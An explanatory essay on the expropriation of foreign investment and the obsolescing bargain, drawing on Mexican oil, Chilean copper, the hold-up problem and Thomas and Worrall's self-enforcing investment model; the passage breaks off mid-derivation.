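# Expropriation of foreign investment and the obsolescing bargain

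## Why a state may seize an investment that cannot leave

Expropriation is a state's taking of private property, either outright or through taxes and rules that remove most of its value. Governments have expropriated both citizens and foreigners to redistribute land, build highways or win control of an oil industry. A foreign company considering a copper mine can refuse to invest, so a government that wants the mine has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise the tax, rewrite the contract or seize the site. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift in bargaining power the obsolescing bargain.

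The mine is an example of foreign direct investment, which gives a foreign firm ownership and control of a business in another country. A foreign fund that holds two per cent of a local bank does not control it and can usually sell its shares quickly. The host state is the government of the country where the business is located. Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, described a local subsidiary as both a national company under the host's law and one unit of a firm that plans globally. The people who decide what the subsidiary produces may be on another continent, and host governments have used many policies to gain more local control over those decisions.

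Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, put direct investment from rich to developing countries in 1986 at $12.5 billion, about half of all private capital flowing between them in that direction. Manufacturing made up roughly two-thirds of the stock of direct investment in developing countries in 1978, and mining and oil only an eighth, so the risk of expropriation extends well beyond mines, though mines are the clearest examples.

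An investor's sunk spending exposes it to seizure. Spending is sunk when the investor cannot recover it by leaving, because it cannot move the asset or resell it for what it cost. If a mine costs 100 and the company could get 15 back by selling the trucks and pumps, then 85 is sunk. A firm that rents an office and brings laptops has sunk almost nothing, so it will soon leave if the government mistreats it.

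### From seizure to slow taxation

Lawyers classify takings by how the state carries them out. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide for treaty negotiators from the UN's trade and development body, uses "nationalisation" for large-scale takings across an industry or a whole economy, and "expropriation" for takings of a particular firm or plot of land. Both are direct when the state transfers legal title to itself or another party, or physically seizes the property. Mexico is the standard case. The U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938* recounts that President Lázaro Cárdenas signed an order on March 18, 1938, taking the assets of nearly all the foreign oil companies in the country. He later created a state monopoly, PEMEX, and barred foreign oil companies from operating in Mexico.

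A government can achieve much the same result as outright seizure while attracting less attention. In a forced sale, it makes the owner sell to the state or to local buyers, perhaps at a poor price. In a forced renegotiation, it reopens a contract that the investor relied on when it built. Thomas and Worrall count outright seizure, forced sale, and renegotiation that transfers ownership as forced divestment. Renegotiation can also change how the money is divided without changing ownership. When the German company Siemens brought a claim against Argentina, the arbitrators found that some of the government's measures served to cut the cost of a contract it had recently awarded through competitive bidding.

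Gradual takings are harder to recognise. UNCTAD calls an expropriation indirect when the owner keeps the title but loses control of the investment or all or nearly all of its value. If this happens through a series of steps, lawyers call it creeping expropriation. For example, a government might impose a special tax one year, cancel a permit the next, and then appoint a manager. Ordinary regulation can be just as costly to a firm, but international tribunals have held that a state owes no compensation for rules it adopts in good faith, without discrimination and for the general welfare.

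The risk is not limited to poor or revolutionary states. Thomas and Worrall give the example of Britain, which changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times between 1978 and 1982, raising it from 45 to 75 per cent. Few people would call that expropriation, but the government did revise the terms after the companies had installed their platforms, and investors have to foresee such changes.

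### What states owe for what they take

Hardly anyone disputes that a state may take foreign property on its own territory. UNCTAD gives four conditions for a lawful taking under present international law: a public purpose, no discrimination, due process and compensation. States have quarrelled mostly over compensation, particularly how much they owe and which court decides.

Mexico had been taking American-owned farms since 1915. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1938), Secretary of State Cordell Hull accepted Mexico's sovereign right to expropriate for public purposes, but he called a taking without compensation "confiscation", even if the government intended to pay one day. According to Time, the Mexican foreign minister, Eduardo Hay, replied that no principle of international law obliged a state to pay at once, or even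 later, for expropriations "of a general and impersonal character". A second State Department note to the ambassador, in 1940, made the legality of any taking depend on "adequate, effective and prompt compensation". Mexico wanted its own courts to settle what it owed the oil companies, but Hull wanted arbitration and complained that the companies had received no payment in the two years since the seizure.

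The phrase is still used, in a different order, to demand "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. According to UNCTAD, payment is prompt if it comes without delay, adequate if it bears a reasonable relation to market value, and effective if it comes in a currency that the owner can freely convert or use.

In the 1970s the governments of developing countries used their majority at the United Nations to contest this standard. The UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* entitled each nationalising state to determine the amount of "possible compensation" and the mode of payment. Norton, in *A Law of the Future or A Law of the Past?*, counts eighty-six governments that supported a resolution in such terms. The Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, Resolution 3281 of 1974, was milder. It affirmed the right to "nationalize, expropriate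 or transfer ownership of foreign property" and provided that the state should pay "appropriate" compensation, taking into account its own laws and whatever circumstances it considered relevant. The state's own tribunals would settle any dispute under its own law, unless all the states concerned freely agreed on other peaceful means. The United States and five western European countries voted against the Charter.

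Later investment treaties mostly adopted the American formula and, according to an OECD report, "largely deprived that debate of practical significance" for foreign investors. But a rule about what a state owes protects an investor only to the extent that someone can make the state pay. Thomas and Worrall observe that even the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, whose judgements are legally binding, cannot ultimately make a host state pay more than it is willing to.

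### A plant that runs for one year

Suppose a foreign firm can build a plant for 100. The plant produces output worth 150 and is then worthless. Before building, the firm and the host state agree that the host will receive 20 and the firm will keep 130. The host moves last, choosing once the output is in the warehouse whether to take its 20 or everything. It cares only about revenue, and no outside court can compel it to keep the agreement.

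| What happens | Firm's net gain | Host's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays away | 0 | 0 |
| The firm builds and the host keeps the agreement | 30 | 20 |
| The firm builds and the host takes everything | −100 | 150 |

We can solve this game by starting from the last move. Once the plant is built and the output is ready, the host can get 20 by keeping the agreement or 150 by seizing, so it seizes. The firm can foresee this before it spends anything, so it stays away and gets zero rather than invest and lose 100. Both sides end with nothing, although the agreement would have given the firm 30 and the host 20. The host would therefore be 20 better off if it could make itself unable to seize.

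Offering the host a larger share does not help. The host would need all 150 to prefer the agreement to seizure, and the firm needs at least 100 to cover its costs, so no division of 150 satisfies both. Building a smaller plant does not help either, because the host would take all of its output too. *Expropriation and Control Rights* (Schnitzer 1996) obtains the same result with taxes instead of seizure. In its model, the host sets the tax after the returns have come in and can take the entire return. If the investor expects this and the two sides meet only once, the investor invests nothing.

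The example assumes, generously, that the host can collect the full 150 without the firm's help. If the output were worth just 15 to the host, because only the firm could finish or sell it, the host would prefer its agreed 20 and the firm could safely build.

Repeated investment does not protect a firm if both sides know when it will end, even though a host that seizes one year's output would lose the next year's plant. Suppose the firm could build a new plant each year for ten years. In year ten the host has no later plant to lose, so it would seize the output, and the firm does not build. In year nine the host knows that no plant will come in year ten however well it behaves, so it would seize then too, and again the firm does not build. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, and it applies equally to a fifty-year concession. The argument requires that both sides know the end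 date and that each trust the other to reason all the way back from it, which real governments and companies may not do. Protection that holds even when both sides reason this way must come from either outside enforcement or a relationship with no fixed end.

### Enforcement from outside and from within

If an outside court could make a host that seized the plant's output pay the firm 130 immediately, the host would be left with 20, the same as under the agreement, so it would gain nothing by seizing. If the host can instead decide that 100 is "appropriate" compensation, it is left with 50, so it seizes the output and the firm recovers its investment without any profit. This is why the two sides fought so hard over the adjectives used to describe compensation.

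The timing of compensation matters as much as the amount. Economists account for delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a payoff due one period from now to get its value today. A higher factor means more patience. At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a payment of 20 due next year is worth 18 now, and a payment of 130 due in ten years is worth about 45 (130 × 0.9¹⁰). A host that seizes 150 today and pays full compensation in ten years therefore gains about 105, compared with the 20 it would have had by keeping its word. Hull's objection to Mexico's promises of later payment was therefore economically sound, whether or not his legal position was.

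Without a court to enforce it, an agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it only because keeping it is worth more to that party than breaking it. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, adds that no third party judges whether anyone has broken the terms, and that the injured side's only recourse is to end the arrangement. Each party therefore weighs what it would gain by a violation against the future benefits it would lose. In the example, the host gains 130 by seizing, because it gets 150 instead of 20. If the relationship has no fixed end, the host will keep the agreement if it puts the present value of all its future dealings with the firm at 140, but will seize if it puts that value at 90.

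How much the host loses when the firm leaves depends on the host's outside option. A party's outside option is what it can obtain if cooperation ends, which for a host is what it can produce without the investor. Suppose future dealings are worth 140 to the host, but its own engineers could build and run later plants that would bring it 60. By seizing the investment, the host then loses only 80 in future benefits, less than the 130 it gains, so the agreement that previously seemed safe fails. The investor also has an outside option, which in Schnitzer's model is to shift production to plants in other countries.

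### The hold-up problem

Economists call the general form of this difficulty the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other party then uses the investor's lack of alternatives to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 for the machine itself. The press would earn only $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, but a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500 and the owner will go on printing, at a loss of nearly $2,000 a day, because every alternative is worse. Without a second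 publisher nearby, the first could capture $3,000 a day. A footnote in the paper calls the relevance to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

Their preferred remedy is for one party to own both assets, as newspapers often own their presses. An oil company cannot do this, because it cannot buy the government. They also discuss two contractual remedies, a guarantee that an outside institution enforces and the threat to withdraw future business, which are the same two that remained in the plant example.

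A host can deter worthwhile investment even if it takes only part of the return. Thomas and Worrall summarise a 1984 model by Paul Grout in which workers and shareholders cannot write binding contracts and divide the proceeds by bargaining after the shareholders have invested. If the workers have any bargaining power, they capture part of the return on capital, and the shareholders invest too little. Similarly, if the firm expected the host to take half the plant's output, it would count on keeping only 75. It would build a plant costing 60 but not one costing 100, although both are worth building. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982) likewise describes investors who foresee the host's behaviour and change their plans to avoid it. A country with no recorded seizures may therefore still lose a lot of investment because of the risk.

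Foreign firms still build expensive things they cannot move in countries whose courts they do not trust. The usual explanation is that governments fear losing future investment. Wellhausen (2012) reports the common view that fear of capital exit makes governments' contracts with foreign firms self-enforcing, but also points to "extraordinary variation" in how well governments keep those contracts. This variation suggests that the threat to withhold future capital protects firms better in some countries than in others.

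## How bargaining power shifted in mines, oil fields and factories

Vernon developed the idea of the obsolescing bargain from the history of foreign mines and oil fields. He coordinated Harvard's Multinational Enterprise Project, which began in 1965, and presented its main results in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) summarises the book's wider thesis that some friction between multinational companies and states is unavoidable, even when both gain from a project, because a company pursues profit across the world and answers to its shareholders, while a state pursues many goals within its borders and answers to its citizens.

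### From entry to obsolescence

In *Six Lectures on Direct Investment* (1969), Charles Kindleberger had already treated the relationship as a bilateral monopoly, in which a single seller bargains with a single buyer. The government controls access to the ore, and the company is one of very few that can mine it and sell the metal. Each side has a worst deal it would accept, and the terms can fall anywhere between those two.

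Once a firm has sunk its investment, the minimum share it will accept falls. In the example of the plant that cost 100 and produced output worth 150, the firm's share had to lie between 100 and 150 before it built. Once the plant stands, with no running costs and no resale value, the firm does better to accept any positive sum than to walk away, so its share can lie anywhere between 0 and 150. The newly possible terms are all worse for the firm than those it would have accepted before building.

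Eden, Lenway and Schuler, in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out the rest of Vernon's sequence. The company is strong at first because it can choose among countries and has skills that the host lacks. Once it has invested, the government's view of the project gradually worsens, particularly if the project earns much more than either side expected and the profits go abroad. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, and local firms appear that might replace the foreign one.

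The host's attitude changes in large part because the risk has been resolved. Suppose that only one site in four holds ore worth mining and that exploring a site costs 10. A company that explores four sites spends 40, and the good one has to return all 40 before the company breaks even. The host sees a site where the company spent 10 on exploration and recovered 40, and the three failures may lie in other countries. Diaz-Alejandro (1976), in *International Markets for Exhaustible Resources, Less Developed Countries, and Transnational Corporations*, notes that discovery often sharply changes what people know about a deposit, which sets up cycles of bargaining strength. He also cites a report that the American company Kennecott was earning 20 to 40 per cent a year on its Chilean mine, El Teniente, in the late 1920s. Part of that return may have been a reward for risks Kennecott had taken, but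 those risks were already past when the profits became visible.

Vernon compiled figures on the share of foreign investors' profits that host states captured. Moran reprints the figures for Chile and Venezuela in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*.

| Year | Chile's share (copper) | Venezuela's share (oil) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 16% | probably under 30% |
| 1940 | 28% | 58% (1943) |
| 1950 | 58% | 51% |
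| 1955 | 69% | 52% |
| 1960 | 65% | 68% |
| 1965 | 69% (1964) | 66% |

The trend fits Vernon's argument, but also other explanations. Diaz-Alejandro lists several reasons why poor countries gained bargaining power. Many became sovereign only after the Second World War, foreign gunboats became less of a threat, their populations grew politically aware, and more foreign companies competed to buy raw materials and supply capital. These changes would have raised a host's share on new mines as well as old ones. If sunk costs caused the shift, old mines should have faced worse terms than new ones negotiated in the same year, but national averages cannot show whether they did.

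Vernon held that firms recovered their initial advantage over host states when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew, as Kobrin (1987) points out in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*. Kobrin gives the example of oil under deep water, which host states found harder to extract on their own.

### Copper in Chile

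Until the mid-1960s, two American firms owned the three mines that produced over 80 per cent of Chile's copper. Kennecott owned El Teniente, the world's largest underground copper mine, and Anaconda owned El Salvador and Chuquicamata, the largest open-pit copper mine. Anaconda depended more on Chile, which supplied 65 per cent of its copper, compared with 25 per cent of Kennecott's, according to EBSCO. The Chilean government received taxes but had little say in how the companies developed or managed the mines.

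The original terms left the companies most of the profit and the selling price outside Chile's control. Edwards (2025), in *Expropriation Without Compensation*, recounts that the Roosevelt administration fixed the American copper price at 12 cents a pound in 1940. Chilean copper sold in the United States for 11.5 cents, well below the London price, and this arrangement lasted until 1950. The low price reduced the companies' profits and therefore Chile's tax revenue. By 1955 the government was pressing harder. When the companies raised their price to 40 cents, an official complained that European buyers were paying up to 47 and said the government might start selling copper abroad itself.

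Chile had by then raised its tax on the companies' profits to a flat 65 per cent. The companies could not move their existing mines, but they could decline to enlarge them, which gave them leverage. The copper law of 1955 was a compromise that reflected this leverage. It set a rate of 75 per cent for a company whose output stayed below a threshold, and lowered the rate gradually to 50 per cent for one that doubled its output. If the lower rate applied to all profits, a company that doubled its profit from 100 to 200 along with its output would keep 100 instead of 25, and the state's revenue would rise from 75 to 100. Output climbed steadily after the law passed, so Chile got something in return for its concession.

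Both leading candidates in the 1964 presidential election wanted more state control over the companies. Eduardo Frei proposed that the state buy 51 per cent of their Chilean businesses, a policy he called Chileanisation, and Salvador Allende proposed to nationalise those businesses completely. Frei won, and the two men took 95 per cent of the vote between them.

Kennecott was the first company to sell. Fleming (1973), in *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations*, reports that in 1967 Chile paid $80 million for 51 per cent of El Teniente, at an agreed value of $160 million for the whole mine. Kennecott arranged for a sum equal to the purchase price to go back into the mine as an expansion loan, guaranteed by the Chilean state, so it put no new money of its own into the expansion. It gave up majority ownership but continued to manage the mine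 and sell the copper, functions that Chile could not yet easily replace.

Anaconda refused to sell its two main mines in 1967 and promised higher output instead. Two years later it agreed to sell 51 per cent of both. Fleming puts the price at about $175 million, and Edwards, who includes a quarter of a smaller mine, puts it at $197 million. Chile paid in twelve-year promissory notes, so Anaconda now relied on the government to pay it, even though that government might want the rest of its mines. Under a 1969 tax rule, Chile would also receive 91 per cent of any revenue from a copper price above 60 cents.

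These concessions did not hold. The copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the left argued that Chile would have captured the whole windfall if it had nationalised the mines in 1967. The companies' success made the agreement harder for Frei to defend, much as Vernon's account would predict. Moran (1975), in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence*, stresses another motive, the belief that the nation's fate depended on decisions by outsiders it could not control. In the 1970 election, the two candidates who favoured immediate nationalisation together won 65 per cent of the vote, and Allende became president. Even the conservatives in Congress accepted nationalisation on reasonable terms, and the constitutional amendment of July 1971 passed unanimously.

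### What the companies could withhold after 1971

The amendment let the government deduct "excess" profits from the compensation it owed. Officials started from the book value of the mines and subtracted all profits since 1955 above 12 per cent of book value a year. For example, a mine with a constant book value of 100 that earned 25 per cent a year had an excess profit of 13 a year, or 195 over fifteen years, so its owner would receive nothing and would owe the state 95. Any average return above about 18.7 per cent eliminated the compensation. Chile concluded that Anaconda and Kennecott together owed it some $400 million, though it compensated a smaller American company, Cerro, for a newer mine.

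Edwards objects that the formula did not adjust for the risk of expropriation, and he calculates that fairly minor corrections would have produced some compensation. The objection is strong because investors who face a real chance of losing everything need a higher return in the years when they avoid that loss. Judging only those years against a 12 per cent standard treats the payment for risk as a surplus.

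The companies no longer controlled the mines or the engineers' daily work, but they could still sue, and did so first in Chile and then in New York, Paris, Rotterdam and Stockholm. Their position also depended on what they had arranged beforehand. According to *Chile: The Balanced View*, a collection of articles on the Allende years, the amendment cancelled the promissory notes that Chile had issued for its 51 per cent. Anaconda had been paid in these notes. Kennecott had already been paid in cash, which it had lent back in return for negotiable notes guaranteed by the state. Kennecott could sell its notes to a bank, and a government that refused to pay would then be in dispute with the bank as well.

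This difference may explain why sources disagree about Kennecott's compensation. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, report Moran's finding that Kennecott's alliances inside and outside Chile won it nearly full compensation, whereas Anaconda had no such alliances and got nothing. Fleming and Edwards both show that the official award gave Kennecott nothing either. Moran's contrast makes more sense if it refers to the loan and Kennecott's other prior arrangements rather than to payment for the seized shares.

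The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 signed compensation agreements with all three American companies the following year, but it kept the mines his socialist government had seized. Multinational Monitor (1982) describes a dispute within the regime over whether to sell Codelco, the state company that held the mines. Some of the regime's free-market economists wanted a sale, but nationalist officers opposed it because they regarded copper as a matter of national security.

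A host country that takes over a mine may still need something the former owner controls. Moran argues that a host's strength after a takeover depends on which stage of the industry is hardest for newcomers to enter. Bolivia nationalised its tin mines after the revolution of 1952, but its complex ores still had to go to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled. The United Fruit Company sold many of its banana plantations in Guatemala and Panama but kept the shipping and distribution, so independent growers bore most of the swings in demand. In copper and oil, extraction was the hardest stage to enter, so Chile, with its copper, could expect to do better than Bolivia.

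Even so, Moran expected copper-producing countries to regret losing the foreign companies' steady customers. Buyers had long paid a little extra when copper was plentiful in return for secure supplies when it was scarce. Chile, Peru, Zambia and the Congo abandoned the companies' pricing during the Vietnam War, when open-market prices were higher. Later, when the companies' price was higher, they tried to get it and failed. Moran feared that buyers would come to treat such countries as suppliers of last resort. Diaz-Alejandro likewise remarked in 1976 that few Chileans knew the intricacies of selling copper on the world market.

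### Oil wells and drilling rigs

Venezuela gained a similar share of oil profits without first taking the fields from the companies. Competition among firms for concessions helped governments in its position. Diaz-Alejandro describes how a few large firms, the "majors", controlled most known deposits and tried to keep out smaller "independents". When the independent Occidental gained access to rich Libyan oil in the 1960s, it threatened the majors' control. A host government has a better outside option when it can sell a concession to either kind of firm than when it must deal with a united group.

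The exporting countries then began to bargain together. According to Moran, they took advantage of a fuel shortage in Europe and the closure of the Suez Canal to threaten a cut in supplies, and the Tehran agreements of 1971 were set to raise their oil income by between $11 billion and $23 billion a year. Sunk costs explain only part of this gain, because the exporters also jointly controlled a fuel that consumers could not quickly replace. Much of the money came from those consumers rather than from the companies.

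The oil companies fared better in Canada, where they opposed the government's National Energy Program. Eden and colleagues cite Barbara Jenkins (1986), who found that the companies defeated the programme by enlisting the American government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments. The companies could not move a producing well, but an oil industry must keep exploring to replace what it pumps, and they could explore elsewhere.

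### Cars in Mexico and factories elsewhere

In the Mexican car industry, bargaining power moved the other way, from the government to the foreign firms. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe (1979) found that the government's power was greatest when the car makers were trying to enter the country, because they wanted to sell to Mexican drivers and the government could keep them out of the market. Once the firms had built plants, they formed close ties with local suppliers and distributors. Measures against the foreign firms would then also hurt Mexican companies, which had a voice in the country's politics. The promise of further technology gave the government another reason to keep the firms content.

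The car makers had sunk money in Mexico just as the copper companies had in Chile. But the Mexican government had also lost leverage by letting them in, because it could no longer offer admission to the market in return for good terms. A copper mine yields much the same metal whoever owns it, but a car plant needs new models and parts from the parent company, so a host that seized one would soon be making outdated cars.

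Kobrin tested the bargaining argument on 563 manufacturing subsidiaries of American firms in 49 developing countries. He selected large firms that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad and excluded mining, oil and industries that mainly export. He measured a firm's bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary it owned, reasoning that many hosts wanted local partners and that a strong firm could refuse them. Ownership cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this measure does not show differences in bargaining power among firms that owned all of a subsidiary. He therefore used a Tobit regression, a method designed for outcomes with a ceiling.

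Bargaining power helped explain ownership, but Kobrin found no built-in tendency for manufacturers to lose it over time as mining companies did. Power could pass to the host country where an industry's technology was mature and its plants had few links to a global production network. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the bargain would obsolesce very slowly, and the foreign firm's power might even grow. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, but the results were largely the same when Kobrin controlled for factors specific to those two countries.

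Ownership is an imperfect measure of who won, as Kobrin recognised. Suppose a parent owns 60 per cent. If it wanted 100 and the host wanted to hold it to 50, it got only a fifth of the way from the host's preferred figure to its own. If it wanted 66 and the host wanted 40, it got about three-quarters of the way. A firm with full ownership may also have conceded a lot on taxes or exports. The sample is also limited to subsidiaries that American parents still held. Kobrin dropped eleven firms that no longer manufactured in developing countries, and any that a host had forced out would have been the clearest cases of a failed bargain. Finally, the study compares subsidiaries across countries and industries, which is a less direct test of change over time than following each bargain from entry onwards.

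Eden and colleagues describe a study by Sushil Vachani (1995) of how American, British and European subsidiaries fared under India's nationalisation policy between 1973 and 1985. Vachani separated the result of any single negotiation from the trend over several, and found that firms with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at keeping their terms from eroding over the long run. This agrees with Kobrin's finding on technology. The finding on size is more surprising because a larger investment gives the host more to seize, though it may also make the firm harder to replace.

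### Bargaining that continues after entry

Eden and colleagues propose keeping Vernon's way of analysing power but dropping his prediction that power must pass to the host. In their political bargaining model, they compare each side's goals, resources and constraints. The two sides' goals may differ without conflicting, as when a firm wants to export and a government wants export earnings. A resource gives its owner more power when the other side needs it badly and has few alternatives. Constraints such as treaties, membership of trade organisations and earlier contracts may stop a side from using its power.

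In this model a firm and a government bargain repeatedly, both at entry and afterwards, over taxes, tariffs, pollution rules and many other issues. A firm can renew its bargaining power by bringing in technology that local firms have not mastered, opening export markets that it controls, or forming alliances with local businesses. It can also invest in stages, so that it has something to withhold later. Vernon's obsolescing bargain is the special case in which the firm brings everything at the start and has little to add.

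The Canadian car industry shows why the number of parties to a bargain matters. Eden and Molot studied nine policy decisions in a market that Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had dominated since the 1920s. These firms had come to be treated as domestic companies, and the Auto Pact of 1965 formalized that status. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built Canadian plants in the 1980s, the government had to bargain with two groups of foreign firms whose interests clashed. New entrants can give a host government an alternative to its existing investors, but the established firms can use their local status to seek better treatment than the newcomers.

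The political bargaining model covers many more situations than Vernon's, but as a result it predicts less. Under the model, the side with more actual power should come closer to its goals, so almost any result will fit unless a researcher measures that power before seeing the result. Vernon's claim was narrower and easier to refute, and the evidence from Mexico counted against extending it to every industry.

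By the early 2000s many business scholars thought that the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful idea. Wint and Grosse (2005), in *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?*, cite an UNCTAD finding that 95 per cent of changes in countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made them more liberal. But Vernon's argument begins with hosts offering generous terms to attract investors, so liberal entry rules are weak evidence of how a host will behave once the money is sunk. In his last book (1998), Vernon called the decade's calm the eye of a hurricane and expected governments to start asking established firms, "What have you done for me lately?" Eden and colleagues thought that his prediction was already coming true in Russia and Venezuela.

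### How far case histories can settle the question

Case histories are good evidence of the order of events and the motives behind them. The Chilean record shows that taxes rose first, then the state bought shares, and the seizure followed. It also shows politicians explaining to voters why each step was not enough. A table of seizures by country and year would leave out these explanations, and probably the earlier tax increases and forced sales as well.

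Case histories cannot show how often bargains obsolesce, because historians choose cases that are dramatic or well documented. If governments seized 50 of 1,000 foreign mines, and scholars wrote about 20 of the seized mines but only 5 of the others, 80 per cent of the published cases would end in seizure, although the true rate would be 5 per cent. Studies of firms that kept their terms can make obsolescence look too rare if researchers sought exceptions to Vernon's theory.

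Causes are also hard to isolate in a single country. Edwards recounts that President Nixon met his CIA director in September 1970, ten months before Chile nationalised the mines, and that the director's notes included the aim to "make the economy scream". Chile's later economic troubles are therefore not a reliable measure of what investors do to a government that seizes their property. Estimating how common seizure is requires comparing counts such as Kobrin's with the number of foreign firms at risk.

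## A model of investment protected only by future investment

Repeated investment failed to protect the firm in the ten-year example because both sides knew which year would be the last. Thomas and Worrall's model, circulated in 1990 and published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 1994, has no fixed end. In it, no court can enforce the host's promises, and the firm's only sanction is to stop investing. Thomas and Worrall work out how much investment that sanction can protect and what the best agreement looks like year by year.

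A relationship without a fixed end need not last for ever. The discount factor can cover both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. If each side values a payoff next year at 0.95 of the same payoff now, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the project will still be going then, it multiplies next year's payoff by 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

### The order of moves

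Each year the firm decides how much to invest. A random factor, such as the world price, then determines what the output is worth. Finally, the host decides how much of the output to keep, up to all of it, and the firm gets the rest. The capital wears out completely within the year and the output can't be stored, so neither carries over to the next year.

The host cannot take more than the year's output, and it never pays the firm. Both sides use the same discount factor. The firm has many projects around the world and cares only about its average profit. In the basic version, the host is also indifferent to risk.

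Before the first year, the firm and the host agree on a plan of investments and payments for every later year. The planned amounts may depend on what happens in the meantime. If the host takes more than the plan allows, the firm never invests there again. If the firm doesn't invest the planned amount, the host seizes the output. Each threat makes the other believable, because a host that expects no more investment loses nothing by seizing the output, and a firm that expects seizure has no reason to invest. The basic model doesn't consider whether the two sides would renegotiate after a breach when a new deal would benefit both.

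Thomas and Worrall include only the firm and the host government in their model, and they justify this by noting how little help firms had received from their home governments. After Brazil nationalised a telephone company in 1962 and was slow to agree compensation, the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that seized American property and did not meet their obligations within six months. The United States invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution of several American companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all its other petrol marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid. Cutting off all future investment has the same weakness, because a host that has already lost that investment has no further reason not to expropriate.

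### What keeps each side to the plan

Let r be the value of this year's output, t the payment the host receives this year under the plan, and δ the discount factor. Let V′ be what the rest of the plan will be worth to the host at the start of next year. The host keeps to the plan if

t + δV′ ≥ r

The left side is what the host gets by honouring the plan, this year and later. The right side is what it gets by seizing the output, after which it receives nothing more.

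To illustrate the condition, suppose the firm builds a new plant every year that costs 100 and produces 150, and the host is due 20 each time. At a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 20 a year forever is worth 200 to the host, counting this year's payment. That is more than the 150 it could seize, so it keeps the agreement. At 0.8, the same payments are worth only 100, so the host seizes the 150. The firm can prevent this by paying 30 a year, which is worth exactly 150 at that discount factor.

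The firm has a condition of its own. If U′ is what the rest of the plan will be worth to the firm at the start of next year, then

U′ ≥ 0

because the firm can always stop investing and get zero. Without this condition the plan could promise the host ever larger sums in the distant future, and the firm would leave when they fell due. In the plant example it means that the firm can pay the host at most 50 a year. A payment of 50 a year is worth 150 only if the discount factor is at least two-thirds, so no agreement can protect the plant when the host is less patient than that.

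That cut-off exists because the plant comes in one size. Thomas and Worrall show that if output per unit invested has an upper limit, there is always a discount factor below which the firm invests nothing. If the first units of capital are extremely productive, the firm invests something, though possibly very little, at any discount factor above zero.

### Why constant terms are not the best terms

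Thomas and Worrall show that a plan with later payments is usually better than a constant one, even though nothing in the basic model changes from one year to the next. The reason is easy to see in one of their examples, which has no uncertainty. Output is the square root of investment, so investing 0.04 yields 0.2. It is worth adding capital until the last unit only just returns its cost, which happens at an investment of 0.25. Output is then 0.5, and the surplus, output less investment, is 0.25 a year.

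Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a constant yearly payment has a present value of ten times that payment. Under a constant plan, the host will expropriate unless it receives at least a tenth of output each year. If the host gets this minimum, the firm earns the remaining nine-tenths of output minus its investment, and this profit is highest when it invests 0.2025. Output is then 0.45, the host receives 0.045, and the firm earns 0.2025 a year, which has a present value of 2.025.

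The firm could instead pay nothing in the first year and 0.05 in every later year, rather than 0.045 every year. The host still values the whole plan at 0.45, so it is no worse off. In the first year it could seize 0.45, but it would lose future payments worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it would gain nothing. In the model, the host keeps its word when the two are equal. From the second year on, the host would lose payments worth 0.5 by seizing, so the firm can safely raise its investment to the efficient 0.25. This raises the surplus in those years from 0.2475 to 0.25, and the firm's profits are now worth 2.0475.

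The delay leaves the host no worse off when it is arranged, but gives it more to lose later. Thomas and Worrall (2018) call this "a growing carrot for adhering to the contract" in *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information*. They add that the speed of the process is limited because the payment to the host cannot fall below zero. If the host in the example could pay the firm 0.5 in advance, the firm could invest the efficient amount at once and still make a profit.

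### The firm's best path

A firm that can choose the whole plan will begin with even less than 0.2025. To find its best plan, let V be the value of the plan to the host at the start of a year. Without uncertainty, V is simply t + δV′, so the host's condition becomes V ≥ r, and what the host still expects to receive must be worth at least this year's output. V also sums up everything the firm has promised, so the firm can solve its problem one year at a time. It chooses the investment I, the payment t and next year's promise V′ to reach

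U(V) = max [r(I) − I − t + δU(V′)]

subject to the two conditions above and to delivering V to the host.

Until investment reaches the efficient level, the firm pays the host nothing and invests as much as the host's condition allows. Output therefore equals V, and investment equals V². Since the host receives nothing this year, all of its value must come from later years, so next year's value is V/0.9. Each year's investment is therefore about 23 per cent larger than the last.

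It remains to choose the host's starting value, x. If the firm needs five years to reach the efficient level, its profit in the first year is x − x². In the second year output is x/0.9 and investment is x²/0.81, so the profit, discounted back to the start, is x − x²/0.9. The pattern continues, and the five discounted profits add up to 5x − 6.2416x².

From the sixth year the whole surplus is worth 0.25/0.1, or 2.5. The firm owes the host x/0.9⁵ of this and keeps the rest. Discounted to the start, the firm's part is 1.4762 − x. The value of the plan to the firm is therefore

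1.4762 + 4x − 6.2416x²

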